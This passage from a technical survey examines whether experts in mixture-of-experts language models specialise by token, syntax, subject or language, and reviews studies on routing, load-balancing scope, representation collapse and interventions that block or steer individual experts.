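The dense networks that separated most clearly into modules had several functions to learn or received inputs through separate channels. Neither condition holds for a language model trained on ordinary text. It learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it, with the same measure of error as a translation decoder. As in translation, the model has one objective, and no labels mark subtasks.

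Large language models are trained on far more varied text than translation networks are. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained language models on web pages, encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers, questions and answers about programming, and a large amount of code. Predicting the next token of a Python program takes different knowledge from predicting the next token of a novel. If Drexler was right that incentives to divide labour grow as tasks become wider, experts in these models should specialise more clearly than those in translation networks.

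### Punctuation, syntax and single tokens

The model in *ST-MoE* (2022) has an encoder and a decoder, each with six expert layers of 32 experts. In training, the encoder receives a text with numbered placeholders for missing passages, and the decoder must produce those passages, a task slightly different from next-token prediction. The designers ran a batch of text through the model and inspected by hand which tokens each expert received.

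Some encoder experts received mostly punctuation, and others mostly verbs, proper names, numbers, articles and conjunctions, or words for colour and position. Every encoder layer had at least one expert for placeholders. These categories are shallower than those of the "innovation" and "leading role" experts of 2017, and the designers say they picked these examples from among many that showed no clear specialisation.

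The researchers saw no meaningful specialisation in the decoder. They measured the entropy of the routing for placeholders, which is highest when the router spreads them evenly among the experts. In the encoder it was between 1.2 and 2.2, equivalent to using three to nine experts equally. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, equivalent to using about 30 of the 32 experts equally. They measured entropy only for placeholders, so the contrast for other tokens depends on inspection. They suggest that load balancing is the cause. The load-balancing rule applied within groups of tokens, and the decoder's groups were smaller and contained a larger share of placeholders. When one kind of token fills much of a group, using the experts evenly means spreading that kind of token among them.

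Mixtral, a language model from Mistral AI, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, and each layer uses two of them per token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy by counting how many tokens each expert received from different parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts. Tokens from physics and mathematics papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of artificially generated mathematics exercises had a marginally different distribution.

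The patterns Jiang and colleagues did see looked syntactic. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and the spaces that indent code always did. They also measured how often consecutive tokens shared an expert. The table gives the range over eight kinds of text.

| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same expert ranked first | 14–15% | 24–28% | 20–26% | 12.5% |
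| At least one expert in common | 45–50% | 62–67% | 45–54% | 46% |

The figures for random routing are based on equal use of all experts. If two experts took 20% of the tokens each and the other six took 10% each, random routing would repeat the first choice 14% of the time, so the repetition in the first layer is almost no evidence of non-random routing. Unequal use can't easily explain the repetition in the middle layer, because one expert would have to take nearly half of all tokens. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words in the same context, so routing in the middle of Mixtral apparently depends partly on context.

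Xue and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about their model, which has 32 experts per expert layer and uses two per token. They compared increasingly fine divisions of the text. Subject and programming language hardly affected which experts the model used. Natural language had more effect, with simplified and traditional Chinese favouring the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean sharing another. The individual token had the most effect. For example, "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". Xue and colleagues call this context-independent specialisation.

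Similar tokens also went to the same expert. One expert's most frequent tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". A third often received "=" and line breaks, which explains why mathematics and code used it more than other text did. An expert can therefore seem to specialise in a subject when it only receives symbols that are common in that subject.

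Which tokens went to which experts barely changed during training, even when the researchers cut the share of code from about half to a fifth and switched to a harder objective. They explain this by a feedback similar to the one described in 1991. Once an expert has learned to process a token, sending the token elsewhere raises the error, so training sends it back. They think the routing settles during the first warm-up steps, but they saved the model only every 200 billion tokens, too rarely to confirm the timing.

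### Subjects and vocabulary in OLMoE

*OLMoE* (2024) describes a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active on each token. It defines router saturation as the share of a token's final eight experts that the router already chose at an earlier point in training. Much of the routing settled very early. Saturation reached up to about 60% after 1% of training and up to about 80% after 40% of training, compared with the 12.5% that random routing would give. The routing changed little when the developers later trained the model, without load balancing, to follow instructions.

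For subjects, they calculated

domain specialisation = (tokens of the domain that the expert receives) / (all tokens of the domain)

which would be 12.5% for every expert if the router ignored the domain. Many experts were well above or below this for distinctive kinds of text. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens in scientific papers from arXiv. General web text used the experts much more evenly. When the developers applied the measure to Mixtral, its experts stayed close to even use on everything, as Jiang and colleagues had found.

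This measure is the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert. It doesn't show what share of the expert's tokens come from that domain. An expert that received every token of every text would score 100% on all domains, so a high score is informative only when compared with the scores for other domains, such as the more even ones for web text.

Vocabulary specialisation is the share of a token's occurrences for which the router ranks a given expert first. The table shows some of the highest scores for five experts in the seventh layer.

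| Expert | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus 98%, pray 81%, Holy 80%, Quran 80% |
| 37 | Sunday 100%, Tuesday 100%, Christmas 100%, rugby 100% |
| 43 | Iraq 95%, Iranian 92%, Lebanon 90%, Egypt 86% |
| 3 | brother 91%, daughter 78%, father 72%, husband 70% |
| 23 | Therefore 55%, So 46%, And 44%, But 38% |

The percentages alone are weak evidence, because the arbitrary word assignments of Roller and colleagues would score 100% for every word. The grouping is much better evidence, because an arbitrary assignment would not put Jesus, prayer and the Quran in one expert and family members in another. The lists are also more coherent than those from the 2017 translation network, though *OLMoE* prints them for only ten of the layer's 64 experts.

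In later layers, routing depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just received. Most of these studies rely on lists of received tokens, which can miss that kind of specialisation.

### Word senses

If routing depended only on the token, "bank" would go to the same experts whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (also titled *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*). They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They asked the model to define the word in the context of each sentence and recorded which experts the router selected.

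Two of the models were versions of Mixtral. The third was DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, besides one that is always active. More overlap is to be expected by chance in Mixtral, so the researchers corrected for it:

score = (experts in common − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

In DeepSeek-R1, two random selections of 8 experts from 256 would share an average of 8 × 8/256, or 0.25, experts. If two uses of a word share five experts, the score is (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.61.

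In all three models, the overlap was significantly lower when the senses differed. The gap widened in the middle layers and was largest in DeepSeek-R1. So context affects routing, even in Mixtral. A token can still go mostly to its usual experts while the context changes a few of them, so this need not contradict the finding about "ed".

It is less clear that the router responds to the sense itself. Two sentences that use "bank" for a financial institution probably resemble each other in other ways, and asking for a definition makes the sense unusually relevant. Olson and colleagues also acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 differs from Mixtral in its training as well as its number of experts, so the comparison can't show which of these strengthened the effect. The 86% difference for "bank" in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* comes from a single pair of phrases.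 The few experts selected for both phrases mostly handled function words.

Olson and colleagues also claim that DeepSeek-R1's experts specialise in patterns of reasoning. They recorded its reasoning in a simulated laboratory game and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into separate features. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", and these tokens often went to the same few experts. But two of those experts also frequently received "reactor" and "microscope", so they may just have been heavily used throughout the game.

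### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the unit of analysis. A subject label applies to a whole document, but the router handles one token at a time. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers share most of their function words and punctuation. Suppose an expert in OLMoE receives 50% of a subject's distinctive terms and 12.5% of everything else. If half the subject's tokens are distinctive, the expert receives 31% of them overall. If only a tenth are distinctive, it receives 16%, which is so close to 12.5% that the specialisation is hard to detect.

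Routers that assign whole sequences avoid this dilution. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reports weak specialisation by topic for such routers and none for routers that work token by token. Freezing the sequence router gave similar results to training it, so even this weak specialisation did not require a trained router. Counting by collection may also miss some specialisation, because, as *RouterInterp* points out, the categories a router uses could cut across the collections in The Pile.

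The number of experts limits how narrowly each can specialise. With balanced loads, each Mixtral expert has to process a quarter of all tokens, so it can't confine itself to religion or days of the week. Mixtral also has only 28 possible pairs of experts per layer, while OLMoE has over four billion possible combinations of eight. But these differences can't fully explain how much experts specialise by subject. Each OpenMoE expert handles only a sixteenth of the tokens, half the share in OLMoE, yet Xue and colleagues found almost no sorting by subject.

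Mixtral's experts may also have begun as copies of a feed-forward block from an existing dense model (upcycling), as both Xue and colleagues and OLMoE's developers suspect. Experts that start identical might stay similar. DeepSeek-MoE, which started from random weights, showed the same dependence on single tokens as OpenMoE, while Mixtral did not. This fits the suspicion, but nobody in these studies trained the same model both ways and compared the routing.

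What experts specialise in also depends on the layer. Vocabulary specialisation in OLMoE rose towards the later layers, while the effect of word sense was strongest in the middle ones. Herbst and colleagues describe a rough progression from experts for parts of words in early layers, through syntax and subject knowledge, to formatting in late layers. They based their labels partly on what the experts output. Xue and colleagues plotted only the third expert layer but say the others looked similar.

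A baseline has to allow for how common each kind of text is. *RouterInterp* divides a collection's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If GitHub supplies 5% of the text but 20% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 4. If each collection had dedicated experts, most ratios in a layer would be close to zero and a few would be very high. Repeating Mixtral's analysis on a newer model produced striking peaks for GitHub or arXiv in some experts, but the paper uses these only as illustrations and bases its conclusion on the distribution of ratios across the layer. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, which is possible even if most experts in those models are general.

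### Why identical experts diverge

Experts start with the same design and similar random weights, and the router at first treats them alike. Counting tokens does not explain why they come to differ. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved that experts will diverge under certain conditions.

The data is divided into clusters, and each input is a set of vectors with a yes-or-no answer. One vector identifies the cluster, and another is a clue whose sign gives the correct answer for that cluster. A third is a clue from a different cluster, with a random sign, and the rest are noise. This is like a collection of restaurant and film reviews that all mention both food and plot, where the verdict depends only on the food in restaurant reviews and only on the plot in film reviews.

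| Kind of review | Food | Plot | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Good | Bad | Positive |
| Film | Good | Bad | Negative |
| Restaurant | Bad | Good | Negative |
| Film | Bad | Good | Positive |

A single expert in this setting scores each vector separately and adds up the scores. The first two reviews contain the same clues, so to get both right, the expert has to score "restaurant" higher than "film". To get the last two right, it has to do the reverse, so it must get at least one of the four wrong. The two clues conflict in half of all inputs, so the error rate is at least 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5%. This is why Chen and colleagues find that no single expert of this kind can exceed 87.5% accuracy, however many neurons it has.

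With several experts, the problem is easy if the router separates the clusters, because one expert can then judge food and ignore plots. Chen and colleagues proved that ordinary training finds such a solution, with nearly 100% accuracy. Each expert specialises in at least one cluster, and the random starting weights determine which. Their training adds random noise to the router's choices but uses no load balancing, so the division of labour is more spontaneous than in the 2017 translation network.

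The experts have to be nonlinear, and those in the proof cube their intermediate values. If an expert's weights happen to overlap by 0.02 with the food clue and 0.01 with the plot clue, food at first changes the weights four times as strongly as plot, because the slope of z³ is 3z². When a clue appears in the wrong kind of review, its sign is random and its effects largely cancel out. The expert becomes better at restaurant reviews, the router learns to send it more of them, and the initial advantage grows.

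In a linear expert, the slope is the same everywhere. Both clues therefore have equal influence, all experts move in the same direction, and the router gets no signal that favours one over another. In an experiment with four clusters and four experts, linear experts failed to divide the work, although they could represent the perfect solution.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves a similar result. By chance, one neuron is better aligned with a task than the others, so it starts to learn that task ahead of them. The router then sends the task's inputs to the right experts, which can learn it without interference from other tasks.

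These proofs show that chance differences are enough to start a division of labour. They are weaker evidence about text, because they assume data with clean clusters and a router that can read the cluster directly from the input. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), training on the usual prediction error produced diffuse routing with no clear match between tasks and experts, with or without load balancing. Adding a term that rewarded routing by task produced a clear match and about the same accuracy, so the usual training can evidently miss a clean division that would barely affect accuracy.

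One reason may be that training never compares the experts the router chose with those it passed over. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the prediction error reflects only the route a token took, while load balancing depends only on totals. They compared the routers' choices in four language models with other sets of experts that needed equal computation. For the uncertain tokens that matter most in difficult reasoning, there were consistently better routes that the routers did not choose.

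### Representation collapse

Routing can also change the hidden states it sorts. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, argue that learning to route draws tokens into clusters around the experts, so that differences between tokens start to disappear. They call this representation collapse. It is a separate problem from a few experts handling most of the work.

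The router's score for expert i is x·eᵢ, where x is the token's hidden state and eᵢ is the expert's vector of weights. If x changes slightly, its scores change only to the extent that x moves along these vectors. The part of the training signal that reaches x through the router is therefore always a combination

c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ

with some numbers c₁ to cₙ. With eight experts and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, as in Mixtral, it can push x in at most eight independent directions. *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2024) traces the collapse to this reduction from the dimension of the hidden state to the number of experts. The rest of the training signal can still pull tokens apart in other directions, so the argument predicts a tendency and not a complete loss of detail.

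If "river" and "lake" go to the same expert, training can move both words' hidden states towards that expert's routing vector. This makes the routing more definite but the words harder to tell apart, and a routing table would show only the first effect. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* argues that tokens share experts because their hidden states are similar. This collapse complicates that argument, because sharing an expert may be part of the reason the hidden states became similar.

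As a remedy, Chi and colleagues convert hidden states and expert vectors into vectors with far fewer dimensions and equal length before comparing them. With this change, the model improved consistently on seven multilingual benchmarks and its routing became more consistent. These results give some support to their account, but the new scoring method could also have helped for reasons unrelated to collapse.

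### How much text the balancing rule covers

The effect of load balancing depends on how much text it covers. The usual loss in recent models, simpler than those of 2017, is

n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The loss is 1 when all experts are equally busy, and rises as the work becomes more concentrated.

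A batch might contain one passage of Python code and one equally long passage of law. If a layer has two experts and its router confidently sends all the code to one and all the law to the other, each expert does exactly half the work. Whether the loss penalises this split depends on how much text is used to calculate f and P.

| Routing | Loss within each passage | Loss over both passages |
|---|---|---|
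| One expert per subject | 2 | 1 |
| Each subject split evenly | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model has two experts, and one handles a passage of code while the other handles an equally long passage of law. If the load-balancing loss is computed separately for each passage, it is at its maximum, because a single expert processes the whole passage. Training then pushes the router to split both code and law between the two experts. If the loss is computed over both passages together, it is the same whether the experts specialise or each take an even mixture, so the prediction error can determine which division the router learns.

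This matters because large training runs distribute each batch over many processors. *Demons in the Detail*, by Qiu, Huang and others, points out that many public training programs, by default, balance only the tokens on a single processor, often one sequence. To balance over more text, the processors mainly need to share their counts of tokens per expert. Comparisons between balancing methods can also mislead when the methods balance over different amounts of text. Qiu and others found that DeepSeek's method, which raises or lowers each expert's score according to its recent load, and the loss above were equally good when both balanced over the same amount, although DeepSeek's method had earlier seemed better.

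The scope of balancing could also explain why the experts in *ST-MoE* didn't specialize by language. In the multilingual version, one expert received both "for" and the French "pour". Each balanced group contained only two to four sequences, and so at most a few languages, which forced every expert to handle all the languages. *ST-MoE* suggests this explanation, but reports that the model usually did worse with balancing over the whole batch.

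### A test with known domains

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, made the scope easier to study by choosing text with obvious divisions, using equal amounts of Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, each in a different script. Their small models had a single expert layer of 32 experts, with four active per token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts of its own.

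For comparison, they built a reference router that imposes this division. Digits, punctuation and many names occur in every language, so they first trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token without context. The reference router sends the tokens that the classifier identified most confidently to the four experts for their language, and learns where to send the rest. It worked best when about half the tokens followed the fixed rule, and the model then predicted text better than with any learned router they tested. Fixing the route of every token did worse than learned routing, even with languages this distinct, which again fits Drexler's expectation of soft boundaries.

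They then trained models with 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope, and measured two properties:

- Routing purity is the largest share of an expert's language-specific tokens that comes from one language, averaged over the experts. If 60% of an expert's tokens are Thai, its purity is 0.6. Random routing would give about 0.125.
- Expert utilisation adds up the experts' shares of the work, but counts no share above an equal one. Four experts with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens score 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

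When the balancing rule treated each sequence separately, weakening it raised purity but lowered utilisation almost in proportion. Balancing over more sequences, up to the full batch of 64, allowed both to be high. The four balancing methods differed little once they covered enough sequences. In Falke and colleagues' models with several expert layers, specialisation was low in the first expert layer and very high in the last.

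The result changed when experts could accept only a limited number of tokens and dropped the rest. Purity fell, and strong balancing within small amounts of text gave the lowest prediction error. This may be why balancing over the whole batch did not help ST-MoE, which also limited the capacity of its experts. Dropping tokens could have harmed its predictions more than specialisation improved them.

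Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on a general mixture of text. They balanced expert use over 4, 16 or 64 sequences, and utilisation was about 0.96 in each case. Prediction improved as the scope of balancing widened, most of all on scientific and mathematical text. This is good evidence that the scope matters in realistic training. The evidence that specialisation caused the improvement is less direct, because general text has no agreed domains for calculating purity. In the small models, a combined score for purity and utilisation had a rank correlation of −0.80 with prediction error on the eight languages (a perfect inverse relationship would be −1), but only −0.28 when the same settings were used to train on general text.

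## Whether experts have roles of their own: the dispute over routing and interventions

By 2026, researchers were drawing conflicting conclusions from which tokens go to which experts. Some concluded that a few experts handle much of the processing on every subject, others that routing merely follows similarities between hidden states, and others that each expert serves many unrelated topics. Researchers had also begun to intervene in language models by blocking experts, rewriting them or sending tokens to different ones.

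### Experts used for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that a model uses whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. They then ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B and identified a group of experts in each layer:

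1. For each question, they recorded the weight that the router gave to every expert, by default only at the last token.
2. They averaged the weights over each domain and ranked the experts.
3. They kept the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, which here means at least eight of the nine.
4. From these, they removed any expert that another one beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank across domains.

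They call the remaining experts a "standing committee". The table shows the committee's size and its share of the routing weight in three layers of each model.

| Model | Experts per layer | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 3 experts, 44% | 2 experts, 30% | 3 experts, 44% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 4 experts, 66% | 3 experts, 61% | 4 experts, 71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 4 experts, 54% | 5 experts, 67% | 3 experts, 51% |

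If routing weight were split equally among OLMoE's experts, three of them would together receive under 5%. Wang and colleagues say that the committee receives most of the routing weight, which is true of the other two models in these layers but not of OLMoE.

The other experts receive the remaining 29% to 70% of the weight. This range overstates how much could go to specialists, because step 4 removes some experts that rank highly in nearly every domain. The full lists of top experts leave much less room for specialists. In OLMoE, the lists of eight for two domains shared about seven and a half experts on average (a Jaccard index of 0.87).

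Much of this agreement may come from measuring the routing at the last token. MMLU prompts commonly end with the same word, such as "Answer:", and if these did, the router was handling nearly the same token every time. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, supports this explanation. It is 0 when all experts get equal weight and close to 1 when one expert gets everything. If eight of 64 experts shared all the weight equally, it would be 1 − 8/64, or 0.875. In OLMoE it averaged 0.896, so the weights were more concentrated than if every question had used the same eight experts equally. Load balancing should prevent such concentration over text as a whole, so the last token of a question is probably unusual.

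Wang and colleagues also found a higher coefficient in Qwen3, 0.947, and suggest that a larger pool of experts amplifies the dominance of a few. But the coefficient would be 0.938 even if the model used only eight of its 128 experts and used those eight equally. The committee's membership is not very stable either. When Wang and colleagues reduced k in OLMoE from 8 to 6 and identified the groups again, only 39% of the original members remained.

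To see what the committees do, Wang and colleagues checked which words repeatedly activated the same member in at least three domains. These included "the", "a", "in", "which", "suppose" and question marks, whereas technical terms were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee controls reasoning and syntax. The evidence for syntax is reasonable, but the fact that an expert receives the word "suppose" is weak evidence that it controls reasoning. The study counts against routing specialisation by subject, but it is compatible with specialisation by type of word, since an expert that handles articles in every subject is still a specialist.

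They also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and let the remaining experts take over.

| Layer blocked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Early | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Middle | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Late | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The model clearly depends on these experts, but the test is not yet evidence of functional specialisation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no systematic comparison with random experts or with others used equally often, so the damage may be no greater than blocking any busy expert would cause. Also, with the late committee blocked, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Blocking must have disrupted how the model gave its answers, so the test can't show whether it lost grammar, reasoning or knowledge.

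### Similar hidden states, similar experts

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* explains such shared experts by something that the tokens' hidden states have in common, perhaps syntax. The router multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix P to get the experts' scores, so the scores of two tokens differ by

Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂)

If the hidden states are close, the scores must be close too. How close depends on how strongly P can stretch the difference. A hidden state has thousands of possible directions, but real text varies mainly along some of them. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along these main directions. Then

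‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(h₁ − h₂) − PΠ(h₁ − h₂)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the most it can stretch one. The last term covers the remaining directions, and the argument assumes that it is small.

In the middle layers of five language models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. To see why, suppose a hidden state is just two numbers, and a toy router gives expert A the first number as its score and expert B the negative of that number. The states (2, 5) and (2, −5) are far apart but get identical scores, because the router ignores the second number. The states (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) are almost the same and get almost the same scores, but they go to different experts because A scores higher for the first state and B for the second.

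Similarity of hidden states is neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient to explain why tokens use similar experts, although the paper calls it both. The paper's own measurements include tokens with different hidden states but similar scores, and small differences between hidden states can change which experts are selected. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The directions that the paper treats as negligible therefore influence which experts narrowly make the selection.

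### Load balancing and what tokens share

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* also gives a mathematical account of load balancing. Suppose each token's hidden state is

h = μ + ξ

where μ is what all tokens in the batch have in common and ξ is what distinguishes each one, averaging zero. When the scores are small, an expert's average weight over the batch is approximately

1/n + (its score for μ − the average expert's score for μ)/n

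where n is the number of experts. The individual differences cancel out, so only μ can unbalance the load. Suppose there are two experts and μ adds 0.4 to one score and nothing to the other. Their average weights are then about 0.6 and 0.4. Training can restore the balance by making μ add the same amount to both scores, which means that it no longer affects the choice.

This could explain why balancing within small amounts of text suppresses specialisation by subject, as *Demons in the Detail* reported. If a batch contains only legal text, the fact that a token comes from a legal text is part of μ, so the router learns to ignore it. In a mixed batch, that fact is part of ξ, and the router can use it.

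The proof assumes a router trained only to balance its load, so the researchers expect real routers to weaken the influence of μ rather than remove it. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens became more alike in deeper layers, and the router responded less to what they shared. Trinity-Mini, trained without such a loss, showed no sign of this weakened response. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two models were also trained with different algorithms, and Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

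### Prompts, answers and writers

The same paper has evidence directly relevant to the standing committee. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. The routing diverged once the model started writing its answer to the question.

The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the ones the model used most on one hand-written paragraph. On prompts about four different topics, this raised the prediction error by less than 10%. When the text also included answers, the error rose substantially. A study that looks only at prompts, like that of Wang and colleagues, could therefore classify experts as surplus even though they matter for the answer. The researchers suspect that gpt-oss is an extreme case because it begins most answers the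 same way, so its last layers prepare for the same next words whatever the question. They did not see a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, a model that does not write out its reasoning first.

Another experiment tested whether routing follows the content of a text. The researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use, and compared these sets with the Jaccard index. The sets for solutions by different writers to the same question overlapped by about 60%, no more than those for solutions by one writer to different questions. The sets for repeated solutions by one writer to one question overlapped much more.

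Each comparison used the same routing network for both texts, so the 60% overlap doesn't show whether two networks develop similar experts. The figure also means little by itself, since two random sets that each contained 80% of the experts would overlap by 67%. Comparing the overlaps is more informative, and suggests that routing depends at least as much on who wrote a solution as on which problem it solves. Because all the questions came from the same mathematics competition, the experiment doesn't show whether some experts receive more mathematics than law. The paper did find that mathematical texts and general web texts tended to have less similar hidden states, and so to use less similar experts, than texts of the same kind.

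The geometric argument explains routing specialisation rather than refuting it. If the hidden states of legal and medical tokens differ along a direction that the router responds to, a linear router can send them to different experts. A nonlinear router would also treat similar tokens alike if its scores changed gradually. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* calls specialisation necessary for using a model's parameters efficiently, but it undermines the assumption that the experts' specialities will match categories people find natural.

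The argument also stops at the router's scores, so it has no bearing on functional specialisation or modularity.

### Many unrelated topics for each expert

An expert whose speciality doesn't match a natural category may have a mixture of several narrow specialities. *RouterInterp* notes that text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so some experts must handle several. These could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which would give the expert one coherent domain. According to the superposed specialisation hypothesis, they are mostly unrelated.

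The paper gives two reasons to expect this. Unrelated topics seldom occur together, so one expert can process them with little interference. Load balancing within small amounts of text also leaves every expert with a bit of every subject.

This is compatible with a linear router. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of features, each with a strength aᵢ and a direction dᵢ. If the expert's row of router weights is p, its score is

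p·h = a₁(p·d₁) + a₂(p·d₂) + …

Each feature contributes separately to the expert's score. If p overlaps with the directions for both spices and computer code, either topic can raise the score enough to select the expert, even though the hidden states for the two topics may be far apart. The geometric argument does not rule out this case.

To test whether each expert has one coherent domain, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into tens of thousands of features. For each expert in one late layer of OLMoE and of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with one coherent domain should have all 20 features in a single cluster, while 20 features picked at random would fall into 50 × (1 −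 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, clusters on average. The experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

Experts are thus clearly more coherent than random collections, but they are much closer to random collections than to a single cluster. The test is strict, however. With 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases might count as separate topics, so even a purely medical expert could score well above 1. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert, although both models send every token to several experts. If two experts share a speciality, one loses its most typical features to the other and may look more mixed than it is. Still, some experts combined topics that are hard to place in one domain. One responded to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

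The researchers next tested whether a description covering many topics predicts routing better than simpler descriptions. They selected 45 features for each expert and gave a language model passages in which each feature was active, including some where the router had chosen the expert and some where it had not. The model summarised them all in one description. Another language model used that description to judge which of 100 new passages contained tokens routed to the expert, as 15 of them did. The score is F1, which combines the share of positive judgements that are correct with the share of true cases found.

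| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has most effect (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages grouped by feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always answering "yes" would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, showing the language model ordinary passages that used the expert gave 0.42, and grouping the passages by feature improved on this moderately. Descriptions from ordinary passages found more of the true cases but were too broad, and only 30% of their predictions that the router would choose the expert were correct. Grouping by feature raised this to 47%, so even the best descriptions were wrong in more than half of these predictions.

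These results are good evidence that no single topic describes most experts' routing, at least in these two models. They also help reconcile the findings about subjects and languages. *RouterInterp* points out that Spanish may be only a small part of an expert's work, even if the expert often receives it. Blocking that expert could harm the model's Spanish without showing that Spanish is the expert's only role.

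The study involves no interventions on experts, so it is evidence only of routing specialisation in unusual mixtures. It remains unknown whether an expert performs related operations on spices and compiler instructions. If the operations are separate, the expert would be a poor module, because removing its knowledge of spices could damage its handling of code.

### Switching very small experts on and off

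Smaller experts should have to carry fewer topics each. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tests nearly the smallest possible kind. Its models have 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, and the output of each expert is

u × s(d·h)

where d and u are trained vectors and s is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. The expert measures how far the hidden state points along d and adds a multiple of u. Because it can only ever push the hidden state along one line, the researchers could multiply u by the matrix that turns final hidden states into predictions and list the words that the expert makes more likely.

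One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and an expert two layers below promotes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. The researchers judged by hand that about 15% of the 8,192 experts clearly promote a single category of words. Another 8% read one concept and write another, for example turning verb stems into endings, and 12% mainly absorb frequent tokens and tokeniser artefacts. The remaining 65% are moderately mixed. The design guarantees each expert a single direction of output but not a single meaning, although the paper calls its experts "monosemantic by construction".

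The interventions add causal evidence to these associations. The router compares a token's position in a 64-dimensional space with a fixed point for each expert. Moving the position towards the point for an expert associated with time raised the probability of time words in 43 of 44 prompts, by a median of 321%. For geography, the median increase was 56% over 39 prompts. Eight other categories also responded, some very weakly. However, moving a token's position changes its scores for all the experts in the layer, so these increases may not come from one expert alone.

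Blocking single experts is a more direct test. It lowered the probability of time words by 34% and of geographical words by 23%, but had almost no effect for numbers or for connectives such as "moreover", because the router seldom chose the experts for those words on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because each token uses only about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts, so a random one would rarely have been active. A fair control would have blocked a different expert that was in use.

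The researchers also replaced the output vector of the geographical expert. This lowered the probability of geographical words by 46% and left the control prompts unchanged, which is good evidence of functional specialisation and one half of a double dissociation. There is also some evidence of modularity, since steering towards time in one layer and numbers in another gave almost the same increases as steering towards each alone. But steering towards time and geography within one layer reduced the effect on time words from 567% to 41%, which the researchers attribute to the steering method rather than to overlap between the experts.

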